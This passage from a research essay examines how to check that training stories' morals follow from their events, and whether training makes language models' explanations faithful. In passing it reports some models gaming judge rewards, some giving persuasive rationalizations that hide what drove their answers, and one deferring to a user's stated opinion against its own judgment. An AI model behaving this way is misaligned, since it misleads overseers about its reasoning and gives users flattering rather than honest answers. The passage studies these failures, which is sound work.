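Another option is to train a model to match morals with stories. Guan and colleagues trained one on real pairs and on pairs in which they had randomly replaced the story or the moral. The model told the two apart 77% of the time in Chinese and 79% in English. But it gave English morals written by T5 an average score of 91 out of 100 and human-written ones only 80, although human raters had found far more of the human-written morals faithful. Most random replacements change the topic, so the model may have learned little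 more than whether a moral and a story share a topic.

### Hide the lesson and ask for a new one

A stronger check is to cut the lesson from the story, along with any sentence that leads up to it, and ask several readers, human or machine, to write the lesson they would draw from the events. Another reader then compares their lessons with the original. If the readers of the dam story write about luck and the original lesson was "prudence pays", the story fails the check.

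Hiding the lesson from the judge is important because expectations influence what a model finds in a text. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) gave models stories that alluded to 27 historical events without naming them. GPT-5 identified the event 45% of the time when prompted as a "deep reader" and 93% of the time when prompted as a historian and told to look for historical connections. Adding an author's name that suited the event's culture raised the 45% to 57%. These stories did allude to the events, but a judge that has already seen the lesson "prudence pays" may look for prudence and find it where there is none.

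Models are fairly good at writing morals. Marcuzzo and colleagues had people rate the morals that three models wrote for fables, and the averages were between 3.66 and 3.83 out of 5. A standard measure of similarity in meaning between each new moral and the original correlated only weakly with these ratings, at 0.28 to 0.35, so comparing two morals needs a person or a capable model rather than a similarity score. For example, the original moral of one fable was "Straws show how the wind blows". A model wrote that the way strangers regard you reflects how people closer to you see you, which fits the story but shares almost no words with the proverb.

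This check takes at least two model calls per story, and more with several readers. Its most likely error is rejecting a good lesson because the readers inferred a different one. It can also pass a bad lesson if the reader and the writer share the same tendencies. A model that often ends stories with advice about prudence may well infer prudence from the dam story, so the reader should be a different model from the writer.

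### Careful readers draw different lessons

Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, measured how much the lessons people draw from a story vary. They translated plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country and language, into the other 13 languages. For each of the 196 versions, three people who knew the language and lived in a matching region each wrote a moral, for a total of 588.

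When two people wrote about the same story in different languages, the morals they gave it had an average similarity of 0.42, where 1 means identical. Sharing a language raised this by only 0.011, which could be due to chance, so most of the variation was between individuals rather than cultures. After reading about a Korean novel, a German speaker wrote that fate takes strange paths, and a Dutch speaker wrote that fate always finds you. GPT-4o's morals for the novel were about love and sacrifice.

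Some lessons still fit a story better than others. Wu and Piper also collected more than 2,100 choices between pairs of morals. People strongly preferred a moral written for the given story to one written for another story, but only slightly preferred morals from their own culture.

A filter should accept any lesson that careful readers either draw themselves or agree the events support when they are shown it. Requiring one particular lesson would throw away many good stories. The range of acceptable lessons may be narrower for short fables, since they probably leave less room for interpretation than the summary of a whole novel.

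People should read the stories too, because the lessons models draw vary less than the ones people draw. For one story, GPT-4o used the word "justice" in 12 of its 14 languages. The models also favored common values such as security and benevolence, and expressed rarer ones such as power less often than people did. A model might therefore reject a cynical lesson that the story supports, like the one about promising an enemy anything and breaking the promise later.

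### Offer the lesson among plausible rivals

People often recognize a good lesson that they wouldn't have thought of. An editor can therefore show a judge the story without its ending, list the original lesson with four alternatives, and ask which one fits best.

Marcuzzo and colleagues' test, MORABLES, measures how often a model can choose a fable's original moral. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose it for 84.8% of the fables, and GPT-4o for 84.0%. Both models date from 2024, so current ones would probably do better. But many of the fables are famous, and the models may have remembered some of the morals, so new stories would be a harder test.

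The most tempting rival morals were those a model had written after seeing only the first tenth of the fable, and they accounted for about half of GPT-4o's errors. For the dam story, one such moral might be "prudence pays", because the story opens with a farmer neglecting a cracked dam. An editor should include one in every list to test whether the judge has considered the rest of the plot.

Small changes to a fable can mislead a judge even if the plot stays the same. The researchers swapped characters, for example turning a mountain into a volcano. They also gave characters traits from other fables and added truisms such as "A fact is a fact" at the start and end. The answer options now included morals that matched the additions, such as "Accept things as they are."

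With all these changes, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 71.7%, and it chose one of the planted morals about 11% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 73.6% to about 63%. Evidently, a closing sentence can sway a judge even if nothing in the plot supports it. This is another reason to cut the original ending before the test.

A filter also has to handle stories that none of the offered morals fit. When the researchers replaced the correct moral with "None of the other options", GPT-4o chose that option only 30.1% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 17.3%. In 38% of its errors, Claude picked a moral that it had called false when shown that moral alone.

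Asking about one moral at a time works better. In a true-or-false version, Claude accepted 92% of the correct morals, but only 53% of the morals it accepted were correct. There were four wrong morals for every correct one, so it must have rejected about 80% of the wrong ones.

Rival lessons also have to sound as sensible as the original. When GPT-4o had to choose between a moral and its opposite without seeing the fable, it picked the original moral 89.8% of the time. An editor can check for this problem by running the test without the story. If the judge still picks the original lesson, it can find the answer from the options alone.

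Writing good rival lessons takes most of the effort in this check. The editor should also vary their order, because some models are biased toward certain positions in a list. The check can pass an unsupported lesson if the other four are worse, and it can reject a good one if a rival fits just as well.

### Change the decisive event

An editor can also change the events and see whether the lesson should change with them. *Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation* (2019) introduced a related task using five-sentence stories. A new second sentence contradicts the original, and a model has to revise the last three sentences with as few edits as possible so that the story makes sense again. In an example from *DTO* (2026), changing pleasant conditions to rain turns an ending about sneezing and allergies into one about being cold and wet. Keeping the edits small shows which parts of the ending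 depended on the event.

For the dam story, the editor would first have the farmer repair the dam. The harvest stays the same, so the events don't support a lesson that credits either prudence or carelessness. Emelin and colleagues' paired narratives already contain this comparison.

Next, the editor would restore the cracked dam and send the flood down the near side, so that the dam breaks and the farmer loses the crop. "Prudence pays" now fits the story, and "luck can spare the careless" no longer does. A judge that accepts "prudence pays" for both versions isn't basing its verdict on the flood.

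Some good lessons should still hold after such a change. An adviser's duty to speak up, for example, doesn't depend on where the water goes. The editor therefore has to decide beforehand which event the lesson depends on. If the editor picks the wrong one, a good lesson will seem unrelated to the plot.

This check takes more work than the others so far, because someone has to rewrite part of the story, make sure it is still coherent, and judge both versions. It may be best to use it on a sample of stories, where it can also test the judge. The two papers on rewriting are about endings rather than morals, so they don't show how often the check would go wrong.

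### Find an event for every claim

The most detailed check breaks a lesson into claims and asks which event supports each one. For two of the dam story's possible lessons, the result would look like this:

| Lesson | Claim | Event that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Luck can spare the careless | Someone was careless | The farmer neglects the dam all winter |
| | That person came to no harm | The farmer brings in a good harvest |
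| | Luck made the difference | The water happens to run down the other side |
| Prudence pays | Someone was prudent | None |
| | Prudence led to a reward | None |

This method is good at finding lessons that a story only partly supports. For example, the story of the astrologer's fall gives little support to its moral's advice about the future.

*PASTA* (2022) provides a model for the second half of the procedure. A judge gets a story, a statement about one of its characters and a few of the story's sentences, then decides whether a typical reader would infer the statement from those sentences. An editor can then test whether each sentence is needed. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a *minimal support* for a conclusion as a set of premises that entails it, where no smaller part of the set does. For a fable, the editor can replace "entails" with "gives a reader good reason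 to accept" and remove the cited events one at a time. If the claim is just as convincing without an event, that event wasn't supporting it.

One of the claims always has to state the connection between the behavior and the outcome. In a story about an honest merchant who finds a gold coin in the road, one event shows that the merchant was honest and another shows that the merchant became richer. The lesson "Honesty pays" would pass unless the judge also had to find an event connecting the honesty with the coin.

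The check can also be too strict. No single event supports the claim that unity makes everyone strong, so the editor has to decide how far a lesson may generalize from one case. A lesson with three claims needs about four model calls, one to split it and one for each claim, but a person can easily review the result because each claim appears next to the event that is supposed to support it.

### When the judge supplies the missing link

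All of these checks can fail if the judge invents a connection that the story lacks. For example, a story might end with the lesson "prudence pays" even though its dam never breaks. If an editor asks what supports the lesson, a model might answer that the farmer was only lucky this year and the dam is bound to break eventually, so the reader learns the value of prudence. That answer is sensible, but it relies on an event that isn't in the story.

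Wu and colleagues found the same problem in logic puzzles and call it gap-filling bias. In one solution, a model's conclusion depended on three premises, but the model cited only two and left out the rule that connected them. The judge models accepted the step, but a program that checks formal proofs rejected it. On complete proofs, three judge models agreed with human experts 71–84% of the time. Agreement rose to about 95% when a model only translated the proofs into formal notation and the program checked them. An editor can't check fables this way, because formal logic can't determine when a lesson is a reasonable one to draw.

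A plausible explanation makes judges more lenient. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 models judged answers to questions about images. They accepted 36–39% of the wrong answers they had previously called definitely incorrect once a plausible explanation was added. In a story, a sentence such as "the farmer thought of the cracked dam, and so he learned" is this kind of explanation, and it may persuade a judge to accept a link the author invented.

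Judges also overlook missing steps. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) deleted 70% of the steps from the middle of mathematical solutions, and three judge models still gave the solutions about 3 out of 4 for completeness. The models did better at deciding whether a single step followed from the earlier ones. To test this, the researchers replaced one step in each of 450 correct solutions with a plausible but illogical one. When GPT-4.1 was told which step to judge, it caught 82.7% of the replacements and wrongly flagged 11.4% of the original steps. When it had to search a whole solution for an error, it wrongly flagged 54.9% of the correct solutions.

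An editor should ask narrow questions. One model can quote the sentences that support a claim, and another can judge the claim from those sentences alone. The second model could still invent a missing link between the sentences and the claim, but it would have less material to work with and no argument from the first model to influence it.

The editor should also plant known mismatches and count how many pass. These should include lessons on the right topic that the events contradict, and lessons that are too strong, such as "the careless always prosper". Shuffled lessons aren't enough, because most are irrelevant and easy to spot. People should read a sample of the stories that pass as well as those that fail, since a story will pass if the judge invents a link between its events and its lesson.

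### How many bad lessons get through?

Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 stories have unsupported lessons, and that a check catches 80% of these and wrongly rejects 10% of the rest. The check removes 1,600 stories with unsupported lessons and 800 of the 8,000 whose lessons are supported. It keeps 7,600 stories, of which 400, or 5.3%, still have unsupported lessons.

The assumed rates are close to some that researchers have measured on other tasks. The table applies those measured rates to the same 10,000 stories, again assuming that 2,000 have unsupported lessons.

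| Error rates from | Bad lessons caught | Good stories rejected | Stories kept | Bad lessons among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | 80% | 10% | 7,600 | 400 (5.3%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, true-or-false fable test | 80% | 8% | about 7,770 | about 400 (5.2%) |
| GPT-4.1, single steps in mathematics | 82.7% | 11.4% | 7,434 | 346 (4.7%) |
| o4-mini, same test | 92.0% | 10.4% | 7,328 | 160 (2.2%) |
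| DeepSeek-V3.1, same test | 94.7% | 29.6% | 5,738 | 106 (1.8%) |

DeepSeek-V3.1 leaves the fewest bad lessons but rejects almost three times as many good stories as o4-mini. All of the models may do worse on real training stories than the measured rates suggest, because the wrong morals in the fable test were chosen to be clearly wrong and the bad steps in the mathematics test were deliberate errors.

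The value of a filter also depends on how common unsupported lessons are. If only 500 of the 10,000 stories had one, the assumed check would remove 400 of them, along with 950 good stories. It removes more good stories than bad ones whenever fewer than one lesson in nine is unsupported.

If two checks made unrelated mistakes, rejecting every story that failed either one would leave 6,560 stories, of which 80 (1.2%) had bad lessons. In practice, the two checks will often miss the same bad lessons, so the improvement would be smaller.

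The 400 bad lessons that get through the first check wouldn't be typical of the original 2,000. The check would catch nearly every dam story that ends with "be kind to strangers" but miss more of those that end with "prudence pays" after a persuasive passage about the cracked dam. If the earlier argument about training is right, persuasive mismatches are the most likely to teach a model to rationalize, so a fall in the share of bad lessons from 20% to 5.3% could overstate how much safer the collection had become.

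### Delete the story or repair it?

The simplest response to a failed check is to delete the story. In the assumed example, this removes 2,400 stories, a third of which were fine. It can also distort the collection. Stories in which careless people prosper by luck may fail more often, because writers tend to give them conventional morals. Deleting them would leave a collection in which good conduct is nearly always rewarded.

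An editor can rewrite the lesson and keep the plot. The dam story would then end with "luck can spare the careless", and the editor would also have to replace any passage that led up to the old lesson. This takes little work, and rejecting a good lesson by mistake does little harm, because another good lesson replaces it. The new lesson is also drawn from events already written, so nobody has to write toward a fixed conclusion. However, the story may no longer teach what the developer wanted.

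If the developer needs a story about prudence, the editor has to rewrite the plot instead. Sending the flood down the near side would work, as long as the later events change to match. *PASTA* sets a useful standard for such revisions: a reader should find the intended statement much more likely after reading the new version than after reading the old one, even though the story never states it. Plot repair takes the most work and is the most likely option to introduce new errors. It also means writing events to fit a known conclusion, and a model that keeps revising until a judge approves may learn what satisfies the judge rather than what makes a better story.

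The last option is to remove the lesson and keep the events, which eliminates the mismatch without requiring a better moral. But deleting only the last sentence could leave the lesson in place, since a character may state it earlier, as a villager does in the fable of the astrologer. Removing the lesson also removes the narrator's stated reasons, which may be what a developer most wants a model to learn.

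A sensible policy is to rewrite the plot only when the story must teach a particular lesson, change or remove the lesson in other coherent stories, and delete incoherent stories.

Rewritten lessons need checking too. Suppose also that an editor rewrote the lessons of all 2,400 rejected stories and 10% of the new lessons were unsupported. The collection would keep all 10,000 stories, but 640 of them (6.4%) would have unsupported lessons, compared with 5.3% if the rejected stories were deleted. Rewriting would leave a smaller share than deletion only if fewer than 5.3% of the new lessons were unsupported.

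## Does correcting the data make a model's explanations more faithful?

Suppose an editor checks a large set of fables and cuts the share of unsupported lessons from 20% to about 5%. A model trained on the corrected fables might choose better lessons for new stories, and it might also explain its own answers more faithfully. Each of these three results needs its own measurement. Researchers can measure the correction by checking a sample of the fables, the model's choice of lessons by using a test with known answers, and the faithfulness of its explanations by testing what actually changes its answers.

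Editing is least likely to achieve the third, because faithfulness is a relationship between a particular model's reasoning and its output, as *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) points out. The same sentence about the farmer can be faithful from one model and unfaithful from another, depending on what decided each model's answer. Making sure that a story's lesson follows from the flood therefore doesn't ensure that a model will use the flood to reach its answer.

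### Training on a model's most faithful explanations

One approach is to fine-tune a model on the most faithful of its own explanations. Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024), in *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried this with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B Instruct. They scored the explanations with a version of Lanham and colleagues' test, which cuts the reasoning short. An explanation scored well if the answer became likely only as the steps accumulated.

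The table shows the average faithfulness score, from 0 to 1, after each kind of fine-tuning. TruthfulQA is a set of questions about common misconceptions.

| Model and test | No fine-tuning | Correct answers only | All of its own explanations | Its most faithful explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, algebra | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5, logic | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5, TruthfulQA | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
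| Llama 3, algebra | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3, logic | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3, TruthfulQA | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.31 |

The clearest success is GPT-3.5 on logic questions, but most of that gain came from training on its explanations without selecting for faithfulness. Selecting the most faithful ones added only 0.02. For Llama on the same questions, training on answers alone raised the score far more than training on any set of explanations. Having the models write ten explanations per question and keeping the best didn't change the overall pattern.

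On TruthfulQA, training on the selected explanations raised Llama's faithfulness from 0.23 to 0.31. Ley and colleagues report a drop in accuracy of about 20%, which compares the copy trained on faithful explanations (55%) with the copy trained on correct answers (75%). The original model scored 56%, so training on explanations lowered its accuracy by one point, and the rest of the reported drop is the improvement it would have gained from training on correct answers.

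Keeping the highest-scoring explanations may also mainly select the hardest questions instead of the most faithful explanations, because a model needs its written steps most on questions that are hard for it. GPT-4 scored only 0.04 on TruthfulQA while answering 90% of the questions correctly, presumably because it could answer them without the written steps.

### Filtering reasons for consistency

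A more recent test is closer to what an editor of fables would do. In *LLM Rationale Distillation for Spacecraft Mechanism Health Monitoring*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write reasons for known diagnoses of a spacecraft hinge, based on simulated sensor readings. A program kept a set of reasons only if it had the right format, quoted only numbers that appeared in the readings, gave the known diagnosis, and didn't mention that the diagnosis had been provided. They then fine-tuned a small student model on each writing model's surviving reasons, along with 2,400 diagnoses without reasons.

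The share of reasons that passed ranged from 22% to 99% and barely predicted the student's score (a correlation of 0.17). The number of reasons that passed predicted it much better (0.92), though this number depended partly on each writer's budget. The best student scored 0.780 out of 1. A copy trained on 8,000 diagnoses without reasons scored 0.868, although it had seen more labelled records than any student. No student was trained on unfiltered reasons, so the study can't show whether filtering helps.

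At least 99.6% of the numbers quoted in the students' explanations were real, so the explanations were nearly perfect by the filter's standard. Sun and colleagues note that this doesn't show that the reasoning was correct or that the quoted values drove the diagnosis. A fable can pass the same kind of check even if its lesson doesn't follow from its events. For example, "The farmer thought of the cracked dam, and so he learned that prudence pays" cites a dam that is in the story.

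Removing visible signs of backward reasoning doesn't help much either. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) describes a filter that dropped rationales whose conclusion disagreed with the known answer. The researchers then searched for keywords that suggested the writer had worked backward from that answer, and people corrected about 50 such cases in 10,000. Few rationales contained such keywords, but more could have started from the answer. Peng and colleagues' instruction to hide the answer had a similar weakness.

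*FaithRL* (2026) comes closer to checking for real support. It rewards reasoning steps that the required evidence supports and discourages unsupported steps, even when they lead to the right answer. The share of supported steps rose by 31.1% on the kind of question used in training and by 6.5% on other kinds. The training improves the model's stated reasoning, but these results don't show what produced the answer.

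### Rewarding more logical plots

The closest work on stories improves the events. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat*, Liu, Muston and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rewrite a story's ending after an early event changes, a task from *Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation*. The model wrote 16 endings for each story, a judge model scored them, and reinforcement learning made the higher-scoring kinds of ending more likely.

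The judges had two kinds of instruction. One asked for an overall score based on whether the story was consistent, had connected events, and was as complete as the original. The other used the critic Tzvetan Todorov's theory that a full story has a stable situation, a disruption, someone who recognizes it, an attempt to deal with it, and a new stable situation.

The reward based on Todorov's stages worked best. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, rated each finished story out of 3 for logic, connection and completeness, and the researchers used the lowest of the three ratings as the story's score. Training with this reward raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score from 2.08 to 2.55. Ordinary fine-tuning on human endings raised it only to 2.26, and the human endings themselves averaged 2.81.

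The three criteria compare the events with one another and with the original story, but not with a moral, so the dam fable could do well on all three whether it ended with "luck can spare the careless" or "prudence pays". The training bears on lessons only indirectly, by making plots more coherent. Liu and colleagues measured the quality of the stories and did not measure how the trained models explain their own answers.

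### Do filters select support or persuasion?

Any correction that relies on a judge can raise that judge's scores while making the stories less logical by another judge's ratings. In the same study, Llama trained on the overall score from a small judge model called Selene-1-mini and apparently reached nearly the maximum reward. But Gemini rated those endings 1.82 for logic, compared with 2.74 for endings from the untrained model.

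The main objection to correcting data with filters is that a judge evaluates only the text, which doesn't show what produced the conclusion. The mismatches it misses are likely to be the persuasive ones, so a model trained on the remaining fables might even get better practice at rationalizing than one trained on the unfiltered collection.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes the same problem in reward models, which score a model's responses during training. Fluent, confident rationalizations can score higher than honest accounts of the reasoning. Some training methods build this preference in. *FaithLens* (2025), for example, trains a model to detect claims that a source text doesn't support, and rewards an explanation if it helps a weaker model reach the correct answer. A one-sided argument can earn this reward even if the model that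 wrote it reached the answer in another way.

Rewarding a model for both correct answers and consistent reasoning doesn't remove the problem. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports an experiment that used this combined reward to train models that answer questions about images. The reward helped keep reasoning and answers consistent, but the models earned it most easily by following correct captions or correct reasoning that the researchers had put in some of the prompts. They relied on these shortcuts and didn't learn to tell valid reasoning from invalid reasoning.

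### Explanations that wait for the answer

An older method tries to make explanations faithful by tying them closely to the answer. Veerubhotla, Poddar and colleagues (2023), in *Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers*, trained one model to answer questions and another to explain the answers. A third model then learned to do both from their output. While training the explainer, they sometimes hid the answer and pushed the explainer to be as uncertain as possible about what to write. If Q is the question, A the answer and E the explanation, the loss is

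loss = −log p(E|Q,A) − λ × H(E|Q)

H is the explainer's average uncertainty about each word when it isn't given the answer, and λ is the weight on that uncertainty, set to 0.0001. The second term discourages the explainer from writing an explanation before it has an answer.

The researchers then gave the final model each possible answer to a question and checked whether it wrote a different explanation for each. With the extra term it did so for 88.7% of questions, compared with 78.4% without it. But the explanations were hardly more useful to another model trying to guess the answer. The average benefit rose from 7.6 to 7.9 points, and it fell on one of the three datasets.

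A high score on the first test can be good or bad. Veerubhotla and colleagues welcome explanations that fit even a wrong answer, because they should show why the model made its mistake. That is reasonable if the explanation reports the reasoning that led to the mistake. But a model that can write a fitting explanation for any answer it is given has also learned the main skill needed to rationalize.

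Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the word "neglects" determines a model's answer about whether the farmer managed the land well. An explainer that works from the question and the answer can always match its explanation to the answer without mentioning that word. The same training on fables would teach a model to write the passage about the cracked dam only when given the lesson "prudence pays". The explanation would depend strongly on the conclusion but not on what led to it.

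### Judging an explanation by what it predicts

The best reply to the objection about persuasion is to test an explanation by what it predicts. If a model says it chose "prudence pays" because of the cracked dam, then repairing the dam in the story should affect its choice, and replacing the farmer with a fox shouldn't. If replacing the farmer changes the choice but repairing the dam doesn't, the explanation is unfaithful, however convincing it sounds.

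In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) built training data on this principle. They had two models (7 and 13 billion parameters) classify short texts, for example as positive or negative. They covered up each word in turn to find the one that most affected each model's confidence, then trained the model to name that word as its reason. In "I hate waking up early", the word would probably be "hate".

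Covering the word that the smaller model named changed its classification of a text's sentiment 12% of the time before training and 30% after. That is close to the most one could expect from a single word, since even the words chosen for the training data changed the classification only 34% of the time. Across both models, three tasks and three styles of explanation, faithfulness improved in 15 of 18 cases. In most cases, training on correct classifications without explanations had little effect on faithfulness or reduced it. The useful correction came from the model's own behavior, which a fable doesn't record even when its moral fits the events perfectly.

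Cheah and colleagues extended the idea to explanations in full sentences. In one of their examples, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and a model has to say whether the motive was to help or to take credit. If inserting "secretly" changes the answer from helping to taking credit, the explanation should mention that word; otherwise, it shouldn't. The reward is 1 when the explanation follows this rule and 0 when it doesn't.

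In the original models, the correlation between a word's influence and its appearance in the explanation was near zero. It rose as high as 0.66 on familiar datasets and 0.69 on new ones. The model writes these explanations after the answer is fixed, as Veerubhotla and colleagues' explainer does, but here the reward depends on what caused the answer.

In another experiment, ordinary fine-tuning taught two 8-billion-parameter models to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their answer. The models still left the influential words out of their explanations. Identifying an influential word when asked and mentioning it in an explanation are apparently separate skills, at least in these two models.

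The gains from training on random words carried over only slightly to hints about a user's opinion, with a correlation of 0.18 in one model and no clear effect in the other. The researchers identified the influential words before training and did not update the list afterward, so some of it may no longer have been accurate for the trained models.

### Counterfactual Simulation Training, step by step

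Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, made prediction the goal of training for much larger models. Their method has five steps:

1. Pair each question with an altered version. In one setting, the original question contains a hint, such as the user's own opinion, and the altered one doesn't. In the other setting, a model writes a related question, for example by asking for the least of something rather than the most.
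2. Have the model being trained answer both questions.
3. Show a second model, the simulator, the original question with the first model's reasoning and answer. The simulator predicts the first model's answer to the altered question. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful.
4. Have the first model rewrite any unfaithful reasoning, up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly.
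5. Train the model to make the faithful reasoning more likely and the unfaithful reasoning less likely, then repeat the process for up to six rounds.

The loss in the last step is roughly

loss = −R log p(faithful response) − 0.4 R log(1 − p(unfaithful response))

The weight R depends on whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator, compared with the simulator's prediction from the answer alone. This comparison matters because a simulator can often guess the second answer without the reasoning.

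In one test question, a user who ate the last donut, which their husband was saving, asks whether that was really a big deal and adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b called the act minor and answered no. After training, it wrote that eating the donut was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer yes, but that it would adjust its response to match the user's opinion. It then answered no. The model deferred to the user as much as before, but its explanation now included the reason for its answer.

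Hase and Potts intended this result. Their reward favors reasoning that shows what the model relied on, whether or not the reasons are good. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator detected 12% of the cases in which a hint changed the answer before training and 87% after. After training, it wrongly attributed the answer to the hint less than 3% of the time, so the model hadn't simply learned to cite the hint as its reason every time. Training also helped with hints that the model hadn't seen before.

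The gains were much smaller on related questions, which are closer to ordinary use. The simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points, and on two of four datasets it rose because the model's answers had become more predictable rather than its reasoning more informative. A fifth dataset, a broad set of exam questions, showed no gain.

The training also worked poorly for hints against an answer, such as a note marking one option as incorrect. On a score that combines catching influential hints with avoiding false alarms, Qwen3-235B rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favor of an answer but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one. Learning to report hints didn't help on related questions either. Accuracy usually fell by a point or two, perhaps because nothing in the training rewarded correct answers.

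An explanation can also pass every test the researchers thought of and still be wrong. A model's explanation might be that it chose "prudence pays" because the story was about a farmer, when the choice actually depended on the barn that appears in every farmer story. A test that replaced both the farmer with a fox and the barn with a den would support this explanation. Only a story with a farmer but no barn would expose the error.

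### Making the answer depend on the reasoning

Another approach is to force the answer to follow from the written reasoning. In *CASE*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning on faithful explanations, as Ley and colleagues did, still lets a model take its answer straight from the question. They added three kinds of training example. One kind keeps the question but pairs it with different reasoning and the different answer it supports. The other two keep the reasoning and answer but either add a misleading hint to the question or remove the question. The method also stops the trained model from accessing the question directly when it writes its answer.

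Averaged over three models and four sets of questions, faithfulness was 37% higher, in relative terms, than with the strongest competing method, and accuracy stayed competitive. An editor could adapt the first kind of example to stories by giving the same farmer two plots, each with the lesson that fits it, so that a model could no longer predict the lesson from the farmer alone.

This kind of faithfulness is narrower than what Hase and Potts tested. A character could lead the model to write about the dam, and that passage could then lead it to "prudence pays". The lesson would depend entirely on the written reasoning, but the reasoning would still leave out the character.

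*Why2Speak* (2026) reports that rewarding a model when its decisions changed after researchers tampered with its reasoning produced no measurable gain in faithfulness. This may be because a model can earn the reward by depending on the presence of some reasoning, whatever its content. Runs with the same reward also differed more from one another than runs with different rewards did.

Faithful explanations and correct answers may be hard to improve together. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-14B with a reward for faithfulness and a reward for correctness. When they summed the two rewards, correctness stopped improving and faithfulness rose more slowly than with the faithfulness reward alone.

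### Has anyone corrected the lessons and tested the model?

Apparently no study has filtered stories by whether their lessons fit the events and then measured the trained model's explanations, or even its choice of lessons. After Anthropic rewrote its advice data, there was much less misconduct, but the researchers didn't measure whether Claude's explanations became more faithful.

Comparing a model trained on filtered stories with one trained on unfiltered stories would not isolate the effect of correcting the lessons, because filtering also makes the collection smaller and can change the mix of plots. Removing the same number of stories at random from the unfiltered collection would control for size, but not for the change in plots. It would be better to keep every plot and repair only the lessons and the passages that lead up to them. A developer could then train one copy of the model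 on the original stories and another on the repaired ones, and a simulator could try to predict each copy's answers to altered questions from that copy's explanations.
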